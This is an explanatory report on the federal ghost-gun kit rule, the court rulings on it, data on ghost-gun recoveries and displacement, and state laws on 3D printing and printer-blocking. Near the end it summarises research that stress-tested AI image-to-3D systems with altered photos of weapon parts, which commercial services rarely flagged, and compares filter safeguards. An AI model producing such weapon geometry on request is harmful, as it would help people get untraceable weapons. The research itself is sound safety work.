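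His other main complaint was about the test for a facial challenge. If a regulatory definition is valid whenever it covers at least one thing the statute also covers, it is hard to see how any definition could fail. He imagined a law that defines motorcycles as two-wheeled and an agency that adds "any motorized vehicle" to the definition. The agency's absurd definition would survive because some motorized vehicles are motorcycles. The majority avoided the difficulty by saying it was using the test only because the challengers had accepted it.

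Justice Samuel Alito's dissent was narrower. He thought the Court should not have decided the case on a test that the parties had barely argued about. But he agreed that the rule was consistent with the Act when applied to the nearly complete kit and frame in Gorsuch's examples. Eight of the nine justices therefore accepted that ATF can regulate products like those, which is a stronger result for the agency than 7–2.

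Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately that a business acting in good faith might struggle to tell which products the rule covers, and mistakes can lead to prison. For most of the offences, prosecutors must prove that the seller knew the conduct was illegal, but for failing to run a background check, they need only prove that the seller knew the relevant facts. Kavanaugh took some comfort from the government's statement that it would probably not charge someone who didn't know they were breaking the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the worry was unfounded because any manufacturer can ask ATF for a decision on its product.

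### The rule since the Supreme Court's decision

The case went back to O'Connor. The Supreme Court had told the parties that they could no longer argue about the proper test for a facial challenge, so the remaining challengers needed other grounds. By then only Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation were left, according to Crump's article for the gun-rights site Ammoland, *Federal Judge Rules ATF Frame-and-Receiver Rule Unconstitutional in Defense Distributed Case* (2026). In April, the foundation announced in *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF’s Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026) that the two had asked O'Connor to decide the case without a trial.

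He ruled for them on 17 August 2026 and entered final judgment the next day, according to CAT Outdoors (2026), a shooting blog that takes the dates from the court record. He held that the provisions on kits and unfinished frames violate the Second Amendment right to bear arms and are too vague to meet the Fifth Amendment's requirement that laws give people fair notice of what they prohibit. On the Second Amendment, Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge* reports his finding that the rule conflicts with an American tradition of home gunsmithing that goes back to colonial times. On vagueness, Crump reports that O'Connor found ATF's eight factors for "readily" too uncertain.

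Neither holding openly contradicts the Supreme Court, which had decided only whether the Gun Control Act gave ATF the power to make the rule. The vagueness holding develops a concern much like Kavanaugh's, and any regulator in ATF's position faces the same difficulty. If the line is precise, manufacturers can design products that fall just outside it, as kit makers had reason to do before 2022. A flexible standard is harder to design around, but it leaves honest sellers unsure which products it covers. A higher court might agree with Sotomayor that being able to ask ATF for a decision is enough to solve the problem.

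The Second Amendment holding looks easier to challenge, at least as it applies to companies. A tradition of people making their own guns supports a right to make them at home, which the rule allows, but that tradition less clearly gives a company the right to sell the parts without checking the buyer.

O'Connor's order stops ATF from enforcing the two provisions against Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's members, and only over four of Defense Distributed's products (Josh C, *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*). The order includes future members, so the number of people it protects can grow, but it does not cover other companies' kits, whoever buys them. Even NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, called the win "narrow but important". Some coverage made the ruling sound broader. The headline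 of TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) could describe a nationwide defeat for the agency, and Schwaar (2026), in *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun*, corrected claims that the judge had legalised all 3D-printed guns.

The ruling did not cover the rest of the rule, including the dealers' duty to mark homemade guns. The two provisions stayed in force against everyone else.

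The government had 60 days to appeal the August ruling, but it is unclear whether it did. It may not have wanted to. CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the president stopped the Justice Department from appealing a different decision that had weakened federal gun controls. If the August ruling stands, other kit makers have an obvious reason to bring the same claims before the same court. It is also unclear how actively ATF was enforcing the rule against those companies by December 2026, or whether it had begun to revise the rule.

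## 2017–2026: did regulating kits reduce misuse?

Everytown, which campaigns for stricter ghost gun laws, says the 2022 federal rule and related state laws helped reduce the use of kit guns in crime. The claim looks right for California and a number of large cities. But the state laws and several lawsuits against kit companies came at about the same time as the federal rule, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the rule caused, and harder to tell whether it prevented any shootings.

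"Less misuse" can also mean that companies sell fewer kits, that police recover fewer ghost guns, that ghost guns make up a smaller share of all the guns police recover, or that overall gun violence falls. The share can fall just because police recover more guns of other kinds. Most people care about gun violence, but a rule on kits acts directly on sales. It reduces violence only if some of the people who would have used a kit gun do not get another weapon.

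### Kit sales

The evidence is strongest on sales. Court documents indicate that one company sold more than 200,000 kits into California between 2017 and 2023, according to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California's Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (2026). Of the ghost guns that police found at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021 and could link to a maker, more than 88 percent came from Polymer80, the company whose kit was Gorsuch's main example. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, reports that Polymer80 had effectively closed after lawsuits and the federal rule, which took away much of its market.

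David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, another gun-control group, thinks the drop in sales shows that hobbyists weren't the main customers, since lawful buyers could still get kits. This is a reasonable argument, but it leaves out supply. When the largest maker closes, hobbyists can't buy its kits either, and some sellers may have left the trade to avoid the licence and its paperwork.

*Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) gives some idea of how buying has changed. It reports a national survey from December 2024 of nearly 13,000 adults, 138 of whom owned a privately made gun. Among owners who got their latest one in the previous two years, 67 percent had gone through a background check for it, compared with 45 percent of those who got theirs earlier. A larger share of the recent guns had serial numbers, 69 percent compared with 54 percent, but that difference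 could easily be chance.

The recent group contained only 40 people, and the researchers say their sample was too small to test the rule directly. People willing to tell a survey company about their guns may also differ from the people police arrest. Still, the change is in the direction regulators intended.

Americans own an estimated 10.1 million privately made guns, according to the same survey, and about half of them have no serial number. Roughly two-thirds came from kits or unfinished parts. The rule did not affect kits already sold, so police could expect to keep finding them for years.

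### The national count

ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, a chapter of its January 2025 assessment of gun trafficking, counts suspected ghost guns that police recovered and reported to the agency's tracing centre. Its counts end in 2023. The California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026) gives figures from the state's own records up to 2025. The table shows both sets of figures, and its last column gives ghost guns as a share of all crime guns in California's records.

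| Year | ATF: ghost guns, whole country | ATF: conversion devices within that total | California: ghost guns | California: guns with serial numbers | California: ghost guns as share of all crime guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | not given | 344 | 44,145 | 0.7% |
| 2018 | 2,648 | not given | 695 | 43,141 | 1.5% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 1,593 | 42,822 | 3.4% |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 5,579 | 44,271 | 10.7% |
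| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 10,969 | 47,221 | 18.1% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 10,194 | 46,752 | 17.2% |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 8,471 | 46,978 | 14.7% |
| 2024 | – | – | 8,345 | 47,617 | 14.4% |
| 2025 | – | – | 6,940 | 46,288 | 12.6% |

Nationally, recoveries fell by 11 percent the year after the rule took effect, from 24,308 in 2022 to 21,674 in 2023, if conversion devices are excluded. These small devices turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. Federal law treats them as firearms, although they cannot fire anything by themselves, and ATF includes them in its total. Police recovered twice as many of them in 2023 as in 2022, so the total rose by 1 percent in 2023, after rising by 41 percent in 2022.

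That subtraction is rough, because ATF's counts are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the same assessment, ATF lists 6,296 machine guns, machine-gun parts and conversion devices for 2022 and 2023 together, but its yearly counts of conversion devices alone add up to 8,740. Still, the devices clearly distort some of the figures. Police in North Dakota reported 17 ghost guns in the five years to 2021 and 998 in the next two years, and conversion devices account for nearly all of the increase.

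Changes in reporting also distort the count. ATF has been training police to recognise ghost guns and to report them even though a trace will probably fail. It attributes the rise partly to this work and partly to more criminal use, and Everytown's *Ghost Guns* repeats this warning. Researchers at the University of Connecticut (UConn) advise caution about the earlier increases because more places had begun to report. Better reporting weakens claims about how steep the surge was before 2022, and it would hide part of any real fall after that.

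Late reports also change the totals. Everytown's *Ghost Guns Recoveries and Shootings* gives a federal count of 25,785 for 2022, about 1,400 lower than the figure ATF published in January 2025. The 2023 count may have grown in the same way since then.

Much of the national fall in 2023 seems to have happened in California. The state's own count fell by 1,723 that year, about two-thirds of the national fall excluding conversion devices. The two series don't count quite the same things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the fall elsewhere was small in the rule's first full year.

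A background check should matter most to buyers who would fail one, such as minors. Among ghost guns for which ATF knew the possessor's age, juveniles had 3.8 percent in 2017–2021 and 6 percent in 2022–2023. A successful rule would not produce this increase in the long run. But ATF pools 2022 and 2023, and many of the guns that police recovered in those years must have started as kits sold before August 2022.

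### California and the cities

California's figures are better than the national ones. The state requires police to report crime guns, meaning guns that someone used or may have used in a crime, or possessed illegally. Its count of ghost guns leaves out antiques and factory guns with their serial numbers filed off. Conversion devices can hardly affect the count, because only about 100 of the unserialized guns recorded each year are not handguns or long guns.

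Ghost guns in this count fell by 37 percent between 2021 and 2025, while guns with serial numbers fell by only 2 percent. In 2022 and 2023 California passed laws that generally ban possession of a gun without a serial number, so more of the ghost guns that police came across qualified as crime guns. That should have pushed the count up, which makes the fall more impressive. Even so, police recovered more than four times as many ghost guns in 2025 as in 2019.

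The decline was also uneven, at 7 percent in 2022, 17 percent in 2023, less than 2 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025. A rule that stops new sales but leaves old guns in circulation would produce roughly this kind of slow, uneven decline. For crime guns that California can trace to a dealer's sale, the median time between sale and recovery is 833 days. Nobody can calculate that time for guns with no sales record, but if it is at all similar for kit guns, most of the effect of a rule from August 2022 would not have appeared before 2025. However, a gradual drop in crime would produce much the same pattern.

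Most of the city figures also fell. The Trace asked a dozen police departments for their counts, and several said they don't keep any. In Baltimore, recoveries fell from 516 in 2022 to 347 in 2023, and ABC News puts the 2024 figure at 309. Between 2022 and 2023, recoveries also fell from 575 to 526 in Philadelphia and from 436 to 400 in New York. But New York police had already recovered 382 in 2024 by November, so the city's count was on course to rise again.

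Eight other cities reported declines in 2023, ranging from 13 percent in San Francisco to 61 percent in Pittsburgh. These figures come from a brief in which a group of cities urged the Supreme Court to uphold the rule, and cities with less favorable figures had little reason to offer them.

Chicago is the main counterexample. Its police have recovered about 400 ghost guns in each of the last few years, and the Chicago Tribune found no change after Illinois passed a state law in 2022. Chicago was under both that law and the federal rule, so whatever reduced recoveries in Baltimore did not work everywhere. Better detection may have hidden a fall in the number of ghost guns in Chicago, or the city's ghost guns may have come from other sources.

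Ghost guns never made up as large a share of recovered guns nationally as they did in California. Weingarten (2025), in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, an article for a gun-rights group, calculates that they were 5.4 percent of the guns ATF traced in 2023 and 3.2 percent of those traced from 2017 through 2023. The national share is low partly because of under-reporting. In California the share reached 18 percent in 2021. Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023), in *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, got a similar figure of about 20 percent using guns whose maker police had entered as unknown. They add that police enforcement of a 2019 registration law may explain some of the growth.

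### State laws, lawsuits and falling crime

California's main ghost-gun law took effect on 30 June 2022, eight weeks before the federal rule. Illinois, Maryland, Nevada and New York also brought in laws that year. Annual figures can't separate the effects of two measures that began eight weeks apart, so they can't show that the federal rule alone caused the fall in those states.

Pennsylvania may be more informative, because it does not appear on ATF's list of states that regulate ghost guns. Recoveries fell in both Philadelphia and Pittsburgh in 2023, which suggests that something other than a state ban contributed to the decline. The federal rule could explain it, but so could the lawsuits, because a company that closes under legal pressure stops selling in every state. State laws can also reduce sales in other states if a seller decides that the remaining market is too small to serve.

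The effects of lawsuits and regulation are also difficult to separate. A court order against a kit company is easier to get, and to keep, when the law clearly defines the kit as a firearm. California officials say that legislation and litigation together stopped the company with the 200,000 kits, but they don't say how much each contributed. The Times of San Diego (2025) reports that recoveries in San Diego County dropped from 210 in 2023 to 129 in 2024, which the county credits to policing, legal action and prevention work.

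The general fall in crime is a stronger alternative explanation. In 2025 California's homicide rate fell by 18.6 percent, but robbery also fell by 19.9 percent, car theft by 25.8 percent and property crime by 14.3 percent, according to the office of the Governor of California (2026). Regulating gun kits does not explain the fall in car theft. Whatever reduced these other crimes probably reduced shootings too, and perhaps the number of armed people whom police stopped and searched.

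But a general fall in crime does not explain why recoveries of ghost guns fell in California after 2021 while recoveries of other guns barely changed. If fewer crimes or fewer searches had been the main cause, both should have dropped. The difference suggests a cause specific to ghost guns, most likely the collapse of the kit trade.

### Did fewer ghost guns mean less violence?

California's firearm homicide rate fell by 35 percent between 2021 and 2024. The state's Office of Gun Violence Prevention argues that the state's gun policies deserve much of the credit, because the rate of homicides without a gun stayed about level over the same years. That comparison is fair evidence against a general fall in homicide, but it does not show which gun policy mattered. The office thinks funding for community violence intervention, rather than kit regulation, had perhaps the most dramatic effect. In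 these programs, local workers seek out the people most likely to shoot someone or be shot and try to break cycles of retaliation.

A rough calculation also suggests that ghost guns played a limited role. They were 18 percent of California's crime guns in 2021, and police recovered about 24 percent fewer of them in 2024. If killers used ghost guns in proportion to their 18 percent share, and nobody who went without one got another gun instead, gun homicides would have fallen by about 4 percent. The true figure could be higher if ghost guns are more common in shootings than in ordinary possession arrests, and it would be lower if some people got other guns. Either way, it is far below 35 percent.

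Ghost gun numbers after the laws should arguably be compared with what would have happened without them, since ghost guns had been multiplying until 2021. The Office of Gun Violence Prevention says that if the earlier trend had continued, police might have recovered tens of thousands more ghost guns in the three years to 2025. This assumes that the count would have kept roughly doubling or tripling every year. Some further growth seems likely, but new markets don't usually keep growing that fast, and the surge had coincided with record sales of all kinds of guns during the pandemic.

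The national numbers are smaller still. Between 2017 and 2023, ATF linked 1,692 ghost guns to homicides or attempted homicides. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* records 20,540 homicides by all methods in 2023 alone. ATF's figure is certainly too low, since police don't report every ghost gun and often list the crime as simple possession or the gun as still under investigation. But the true figure would have to be many times higher for kit guns to explain much of the national change in homicides.

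### Studies with a comparison

*Tracking the Untraceable* (Newman 2025), a student paper from Duke University, estimates the effect of state ghost-gun laws on homicide in nine states from 2013 to 2023. It compares each state's homicide rate before and after its law, adjusting for lasting differences between the states and for changes that affected all nine in the same year. Firearm homicides fell by 1.28 per 100,000 people after the laws, or about 30 percent. Homicides by other means rose by 0.22 per 100,000, which might mean that some killers switched weapons. Total homicides fell by an estimated 18 percent, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

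All nine states had passed laws by July 2022, so the study has no comparison group that stayed unregulated. It compares states that acted early with states that acted late. Much of the contrast therefore depends on the pandemic years, when homicide rates changed sharply, and perhaps differently from state to state. Nine states is also a very small sample for this kind of statistical analysis.

The estimate is also too big to be believable. Laws against ghost guns could hardly prevent 30 percent of gun killings when ghost guns were about one in twenty of the guns that ATF traced. Newman calls many of the effect sizes "not entirely plausible" and suggests that the low end of the statistical range, a fall of about 4 percent, is more credible. That figure matches the rough arithmetic for California, but choosing the most believable number from a wide range does not measure the effect.

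Newman also compared the rate of gun killings in California with the national rate while ghost guns were spreading in the state. California's rate fell relative to the national rate between 2017 and 2019, and rose only slightly faster between 2019 and 2021. If ghost guns had been a major cause of killings, California's rate should have risen more relative to the national rate, because the state had by far the most ghost guns.

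*Ghost Gun Recoveries Associated with Suicide Rates in California* (NYU School of Global Public Health, 2026) describes a second study, which compared California's counties from 2014 to 2023. For every 20 ghost guns that police recovered per 100,000 people, the firearm suicide rate was 6.4 percent higher the following year. The researchers found no significant link with firearm homicide or with firearm deaths overall. They studied how common ghost guns were, not the effect of any rule, and recoveries depend on police effort as well as the number of guns. But if the suicide result holds up, an evaluation of crime alone would miss part of the benefit of controlling kits.

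Neither study isolates the federal rule. It began everywhere on the same day, so there is no American state without it to compare with.

### An invented example of displacement

Displacement could make a rule look successful when nothing important has changed. The invented numbers below show the guns that police in one city recover in a year before a rule on kits and in a year after it.

| Type of gun (invented figures) | Before | After |
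|---|---|---|
| Kit guns | 100 | 50 |
| Printed guns | 5 | 25 |
| Other guns | 895 | 925 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The total number of guns has not changed, although a campaigner could truthfully say that kit guns have halved. There are 50 fewer kit guns, but 20 more printed guns and 30 more guns of other kinds. Ghost guns overall have fallen by 29 percent, from 105 to 75.

We can't tell from the totals whether the rule failed, because we don't know what would have happened without it. If all 50 people who would have used a kit found another gun, the city is about as dangerous as before. But the table would look the same if none of them had found another gun and 50 other people had armed themselves for unrelated reasons. In that case, the city would have had 1,050 guns without the rule, so the rule reduced the total by 50.

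Even if the rule led to complete displacement and prevented no crime, it might still have helped detectives in this city. If the 30 extra guns in the last row came from licensed makers and still have their serial numbers, police can try to trace them. They can't trace the 20 extra printed guns this way.

The real figures from California look better than the invented ones. Between 2021 and 2025, recoveries of ghost guns fell by 4,029, recoveries of ordinary guns (those with serial numbers) fell by 933, and total recoveries fell by 5,307, so ordinary guns did not rise to fill the gap. Former kit buyers may still have kept recoveries of ordinary guns from falling further while crime was dropping so quickly. But those recoveries have changed only a little from year to year since 2010, so they may never have followed the crime rate closely.

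California's totals are much weaker evidence of displacement from kits to printed guns, because the state counts both as ghost guns. If printed guns became more common, as police reports suggest, then kit guns fell by more than 37 percent and some of their users moved to printers. Kits probably still made up most ghost guns at the end of ATF's series. The Trace (2025) reports that they account for the vast majority of the more than 92,000 ghost guns recovered from 2017 to 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* is sceptical of new bans, yet it quotes an interviewee who says that police rarely see fully printed guns, a category that excludes the more common guns with only a printed frame.

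### What would settle it

The most useful missing figure is a monthly count of recovered guns by how they were made, with separate entries for kits, printed frames and milled frames. In August 2024, ATF improved its reporting system so that police can more easily record ghost guns and conversion devices, including printed ones. The rule had begun two years earlier, so there is no matching record from before it. Police laboratories could partly fill this gap by taking a random sample of the ghost guns still in storage from each year since 2019 and classifying them all the same way.

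Researchers also need kit companies' sales records, some of which have come out in court. These could show where kits went and when the supply stopped. If the federal rule had an effect, recoveries should have fallen most in places that had bought many kits and had no state law. Recoveries should have changed less in 2022 in states such as New Jersey and Washington, which had laws by 2019. The test would be imperfect, because buyers in those states may have been ordering kits from elsewhere until the federal rule stopped them.

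Measuring displacement itself would require asking the people involved, for example by interviewing people in prison for gun offences about where they got their last gun, what they had tried first, and whether they had ever given up trying to get one. Records of recovered guns cannot show who gave up, and a rule like this prevents harm mainly by leading people to give up.

Court rulings may also provide a test of whether the rule worked. O'Connor's August 2026 order is too narrow to do so, but later rulings might exempt the big kit sellers from the rule. If ghost guns then increased in states without their own ghost-gun laws but not in other states, that would be better evidence that the rule worked than anything from the years it was in force.

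## 2019–2026: the move to printed parts and proposals to control printers

According to Everytown, people who can no longer easily buy a kit are turning to 3D printers. Police are finding more printed guns than they did in 2019, but the numbers are still small and the growth began before the 2022 rule. People who print a frame at home don't buy it from a seller, so some prosecutors and legislators want to control the printer instead. New York and California both passed laws in 2026 on software that would block printers from making gun parts. Neither law is likely to affect printer sales before about 2029, and either might never affect them.

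### How many printed guns police find

In *The Emergence of 3D-Printed Firearms* (2024), Schaufelbühl and colleagues counted 186 law enforcement encounters with printed guns worldwide between mid-2014 and August 2023, 110 of them in North America, according to Everytown's summary. They found 13 times as many in 2020–2022 as in the previous three years. Given the total, those earlier years had at most about 13 encounters, so if the researchers missed a handful of early cases, the true increase was much smaller.

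They worked from media and police reports, which cover printed guns unevenly. Journalists are more likely to cover a printed gun if it is a novelty or belongs to an extremist, and may not report an ordinary arrest over a pistol with a printed frame. Police may not notice that a frame is printed, or may record the weapon only as a ghost gun. Better detection may therefore account for part of the rise, as it does for ghost guns in general.

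A count of encounters is also a poor measure of the number of guns. In 2024, police in New York State took more than 100 printed guns from one man. Other seizures are less relevant than they sound. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's printer bill, supported it with a case in which police in Santa Rosa seized three printers and 167 guns. Her statement, which appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), adds that 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers. Those 150 guns must once have had serial numbers, so most of the guns seized presumably came from factories.

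Everytown has also collected figures from city police. In the 20 cities with five years of data, police recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025), an NPR report. This is about a tenfold rise, to an average of 16 guns per city. Nick Suplina of Everytown told Newsday that recoveries were doubling or tripling every year in some big cities, much as kit guns had done earlier. Average growth across the 20 cities was nearer 80 percent a year, but his comparison with kit guns is fair, since the national ghost-gun count grew almost twelvefold between 2017 and 2021. Printed guns may not reach the same numbers, because a kit buyer only had to place an order, while a person who prints a gun has to learn to use a machine or find someone who can.

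National figures give little information about how many guns are printed. The Justice Department's inspector general asked ATF in December 2021 to track printed guns better. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that ATF's later count of privately made guns did not show how many came from printers.

### Whether the rule on kits caused the growth

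The 2022 rule can't explain most of the early rise. It took effect in late August 2022, four months before the end of the three-year period in which encounters grew thirteenfold. Online sharing of gun designs had begun to accelerate in 2019. 76 of the 186 encounters happened outside North America, where an American rule on kit sales could have had little effect. In 2019, a neo-Nazi carrying at least one gun with printed parts tried to storm a synagogue in Halle, Germany. He failed to get in and shot four people elsewhere, killing two.

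Cheaper printers are a more likely cause of the early growth. Everytown reports that a reliable entry-level machine now costs as little as $250, and newer models automate much of the setup that used to deter beginners.

The rule may still have contributed after 2022. David Pucino of Giffords told WYSU that printed guns were growing fastest in the places with the strongest gun laws and mattered less where guns are easier to get. That pattern would fit people switching from kits to printing, but it could also appear if kits had never existed, because strong laws make every kind of gun harder to buy and so make printing more attractive.

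Good Morning America reports that New York City police seized 438 ghost guns in 2024, almost the same number as in 2022. If more of these guns were printed in 2024, fewer must have been made from kits, but the totals don't separate the two. It seems plausible that the shortage of kits sped up a shift to printing that cheap printers had already started, but the available counts don't show by how much.

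### Guns with no regulated part

A legislature could regulate guns with printed frames by requiring background checks for the barrels and slides that their makers still have to buy. Hybrid designs undermine that option because their unprinted parts are ordinary hardware, so a hybrid may contain nothing that was sold as a gun part. A legislature can't sensibly require serial numbers or background checks for goods that every hardware shop sells, and a shopkeeper can't tell which customer is building a gun. ATF left raw materials out of its 2022 rule for much the same reason.

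The finished weapon is still a firearm, and in a country with strict licensing its owner is committing a serious offence. But the authorities lose the chance to have a dealer check the buyer and record the sale. Everytown therefore sees hybrids as a particular threat to European gun laws, which rely on controlling who can buy guns and their components.

Hybrids currently matter less in the United States, because an American who prints a frame can legally buy the other parts without a check. They would matter more if Congress or the states began to regulate barrels and slides. In a 2023 study of design files, Schaufelbühl and colleagues found that people were already moving from almost fully printed guns towards hybrids and guns with printed frames. Hybrids would therefore be available as a substitute when such a rule took effect, whereas printed frames were less readily available when kits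 first became popular.

### State laws on making guns at home

Federal law lets people make guns for their own use, but by July 2025 fifteen states had restricted the practice. Everytown groups these states' laws roughly as follows.

| What the law does | States |
|---|---|
| Allows home manufacture but requires serial numbers | Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Vermont |
| Bans printing guns without a manufacturer's licence | California, Colorado, Delaware, Hawaii, New Jersey, Rhode Island |
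| Bans making guns by any method without a licence | Nevada, Washington |
| Bans possession of frames and receivers without serial numbers | New York, Oregon |

The five states in the first row try to regulate homemade guns like other guns. In many of them, the maker must also pass a background check or hold the state's licence to own a gun. In the other ten states, an unlicensed person cannot legally print an unmarked gun.

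New York went further in its 2026 budget law, the New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026). Making a ghost gun, an unfinished frame or a major gun component is now a felony. Giving someone gun-making code is a misdemeanor unless the recipient holds both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence. The law exempts senders who reasonably believe that the recipient will not use the code to break this part of the law, which may protect some researchers and journalists. Possessing such code with intent to make an illegal gun is also a misdemeanor, so police can act before anyone prints anything, if prosecutors can prove the intent.

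All these laws are hard to enforce, as Everytown itself says, because people make the guns in private with equipment that anyone can buy. There is no dealer to inspect, and often no shipment or sales record that would attract attention. Police may find a workshop only while investigating something else. In February 2026, an investigation into drugs and identity theft led officers to a San Francisco home with several printed guns and a printer, according to Everytown's letter in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

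A serial-number rule is also limited because the people most willing to comply with it are the ones who would pass a background check anyway. It can still help police trace a gun that a law-abiding hobbyist later loses or sells. The bans allow police to bring charges when they search a home and find printed weapons or parts, before anyone is shot. In October 2025, a task force in Santa Clara County arrested a man on probation for domestic violence and found a printer running in his closet, along with two loaded weapons and 35 machine-gun conversion devices.

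### The case for controlling the printer

Before a design file can be printed, software called a slicer divides the model into thin layers and turns them into movement instructions, which the printer's built-in software, or firmware, carries out. Blocking software would examine the job at one of these stages and refuse it if it appeared to be a gun part. It could compare the job with a library of known gun files, or analyse the shape for features typical of guns. ABC News reports that Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, likened the idea to a phone app that identifies trees from photographs.

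Everytown cites colour printers as a precedent. When they became good enough to copy banknotes, manufacturers built in technology to prevent this, and it is still in use. This shows that an industry can put a restriction into a general-purpose machine without ruining the product. But recognising banknotes is easier than recognising gun parts. There are a limited number of banknote designs, each looks the same every time, and the central bank that designs them can add marks for machines to find. Gun parts vary, their designers don't want to help, and new designs keep appearing.

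Prosecutors first sought voluntary changes. In March 2025 Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, wrote to Creality, a large Chinese printer manufacturer whose machines had appeared in several of his office's gun cases. Bragg (2025) asked for a meeting and urged the company to adopt safeguards such as detection software one firm was already selling to schools and libraries. According to Good Morning America, he also wanted Creality to remove weapon files from its online service and ban weapon-making in its user agreement.

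Four months later, Everytown reported that no manufacturer had built blocking into its printers. In June 2026 twenty prosecutors, including Bragg, sent a similar request to Creality and two competitors, Bambu Lab and Flashforge (Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies*, 2026). The need for another request suggests that persuasion had not achieved much. A company that voluntarily blocks gun parts has to pay for the blocking and deal with complaints about wrongly refused jobs, while its competitors can avoid both.

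### The laws of 2026

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first American law on the subject in May 2026. It would ban the sale of any printer without blocking technology, which must check each file and block any that would produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law's definition of a printer includes computer-controlled machines that cut material away, so it could apply to some milling machines. Buyers with both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence can get permission for an unrestricted machine.

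If everyone uses the full time allowed, the ban would start around the middle of 2029. State agencies had 90 days to set up a working group of experts, which has a year to recommend standards. The state then has nine months to write regulations, and the ban starts a year after that. If the working group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write regulations until the group changes its mind.

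The law's civil penalty of $5,000 per product also might not apply to companies that sell only printers. It covers a "gun industry member", meaning a business that deals in guns, ammunition, accessories, parts or gun-making code. The attorney general can still ask a court to stop a printer company's sales, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

California's law, AB 2047, began as a much stronger bill. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in June 2026, which Everytown sponsored, would have required the state Department of Justice to publish performance standards by September 2028. Printer manufacturers would then have had to attest that each model met them. From December 2029, anyone who sold an unapproved printer would have risked a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Disabling the blocking software to make guns would have been a crime.

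The final law drops that timetable, along with the attestations and the new crime. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the department must check every quarter, starting no later than July 2027, whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, the department has two years to issue guidance or regulations, and printers sold in the state must meet the standard. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking. The law does not require ASTM to write a standard, so the ban might never take effect.

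The Assembly approved this version by 60 votes to 18. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, an article for the trade news site Fabbaloo, Stevenson (2026) wrote that the result seemed to satisfy everyone. That may be because supporters got a law without printer companies taking on any immediate duties. Legislators in both states left others to decide the hardest question, whether the technology works well enough.

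### How well detection works

People close to the technology disagree about whether it will work. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-search software, told the Associated Press that the method was mature and ready for this use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supported the New York and California legislation but said "it's not going to work" and called it mainly a political statement. According to NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), which urged members to seek a veto, printing professionals believe that blocking technology cannot be built at all.

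Research on a related problem suggests that filters can catch most dangerous shapes, but only by rejecting many harmless ones. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems that turn a photograph into a printable 3D model, using 1,057 altered pictures of knuckle-dusters, gun parts, lock-opening tools and realistic replicas. The commercial services flagged only three requests, or 0.28 percent.

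The researchers then tried several safeguards. Off-the-shelf filters that examined the photographs caught at best 27 percent of the harmful ones, and in one case none. An image filter that the team trained itself did much better, though it wrongly rejected 7.4 percent of harmless objects that resembled harmful ones. Two other methods, filtering the finished shapes and retraining the AI system to avoid dangerous ones, also stopped more than the off-the-shelf filters did, but they wrongly rejected more than 30 percent of the look-alikes. The combined safeguards let through less than 1 percent of the harmful shapes but wrongly blocked 11 percent of harmless items.

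These error rates don't apply directly to printers. The test covered AI systems that generate a shape from a picture, while a printer receives a complete model. A filter could also compare that model with a library of known gun files. The test included many difficult look-alikes, but most people print toys, brackets and vases, so a printer filter might make far fewer mistakes on ordinary jobs.

But even a small error rate could block many more harmless jobs than gun parts, because so few print jobs are gun parts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, people in a state send a million jobs to their printers and 100 are gun parts. A filter that wrongly rejected one harmless job in a thousand would block about 1,000 harmless jobs to stop at most 100 gun parts. If it wrongly rejected 11 percent of harmless jobs, it would block about 110,000.

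### Objections and replies

False matches are therefore the most serious technical objection. Amanda Barros Farrar, writing for the Syracuse Law Review's website, notes that many gun parts resemble common printed objects such as pipes and hooks (Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*). Stevenson gives the example of a model hand drill, which looks somewhat like a gun. Supporters can reply that no safety system is perfect and that regulators can decide how many mistakes are acceptable. California's June bill would have required standards for both false matches and missed guns, without requiring perfect detection. That seems sensible, but regulators would still have to decide how strict to make the filter, and a stricter one would stop more guns but inconvenience more innocent users.

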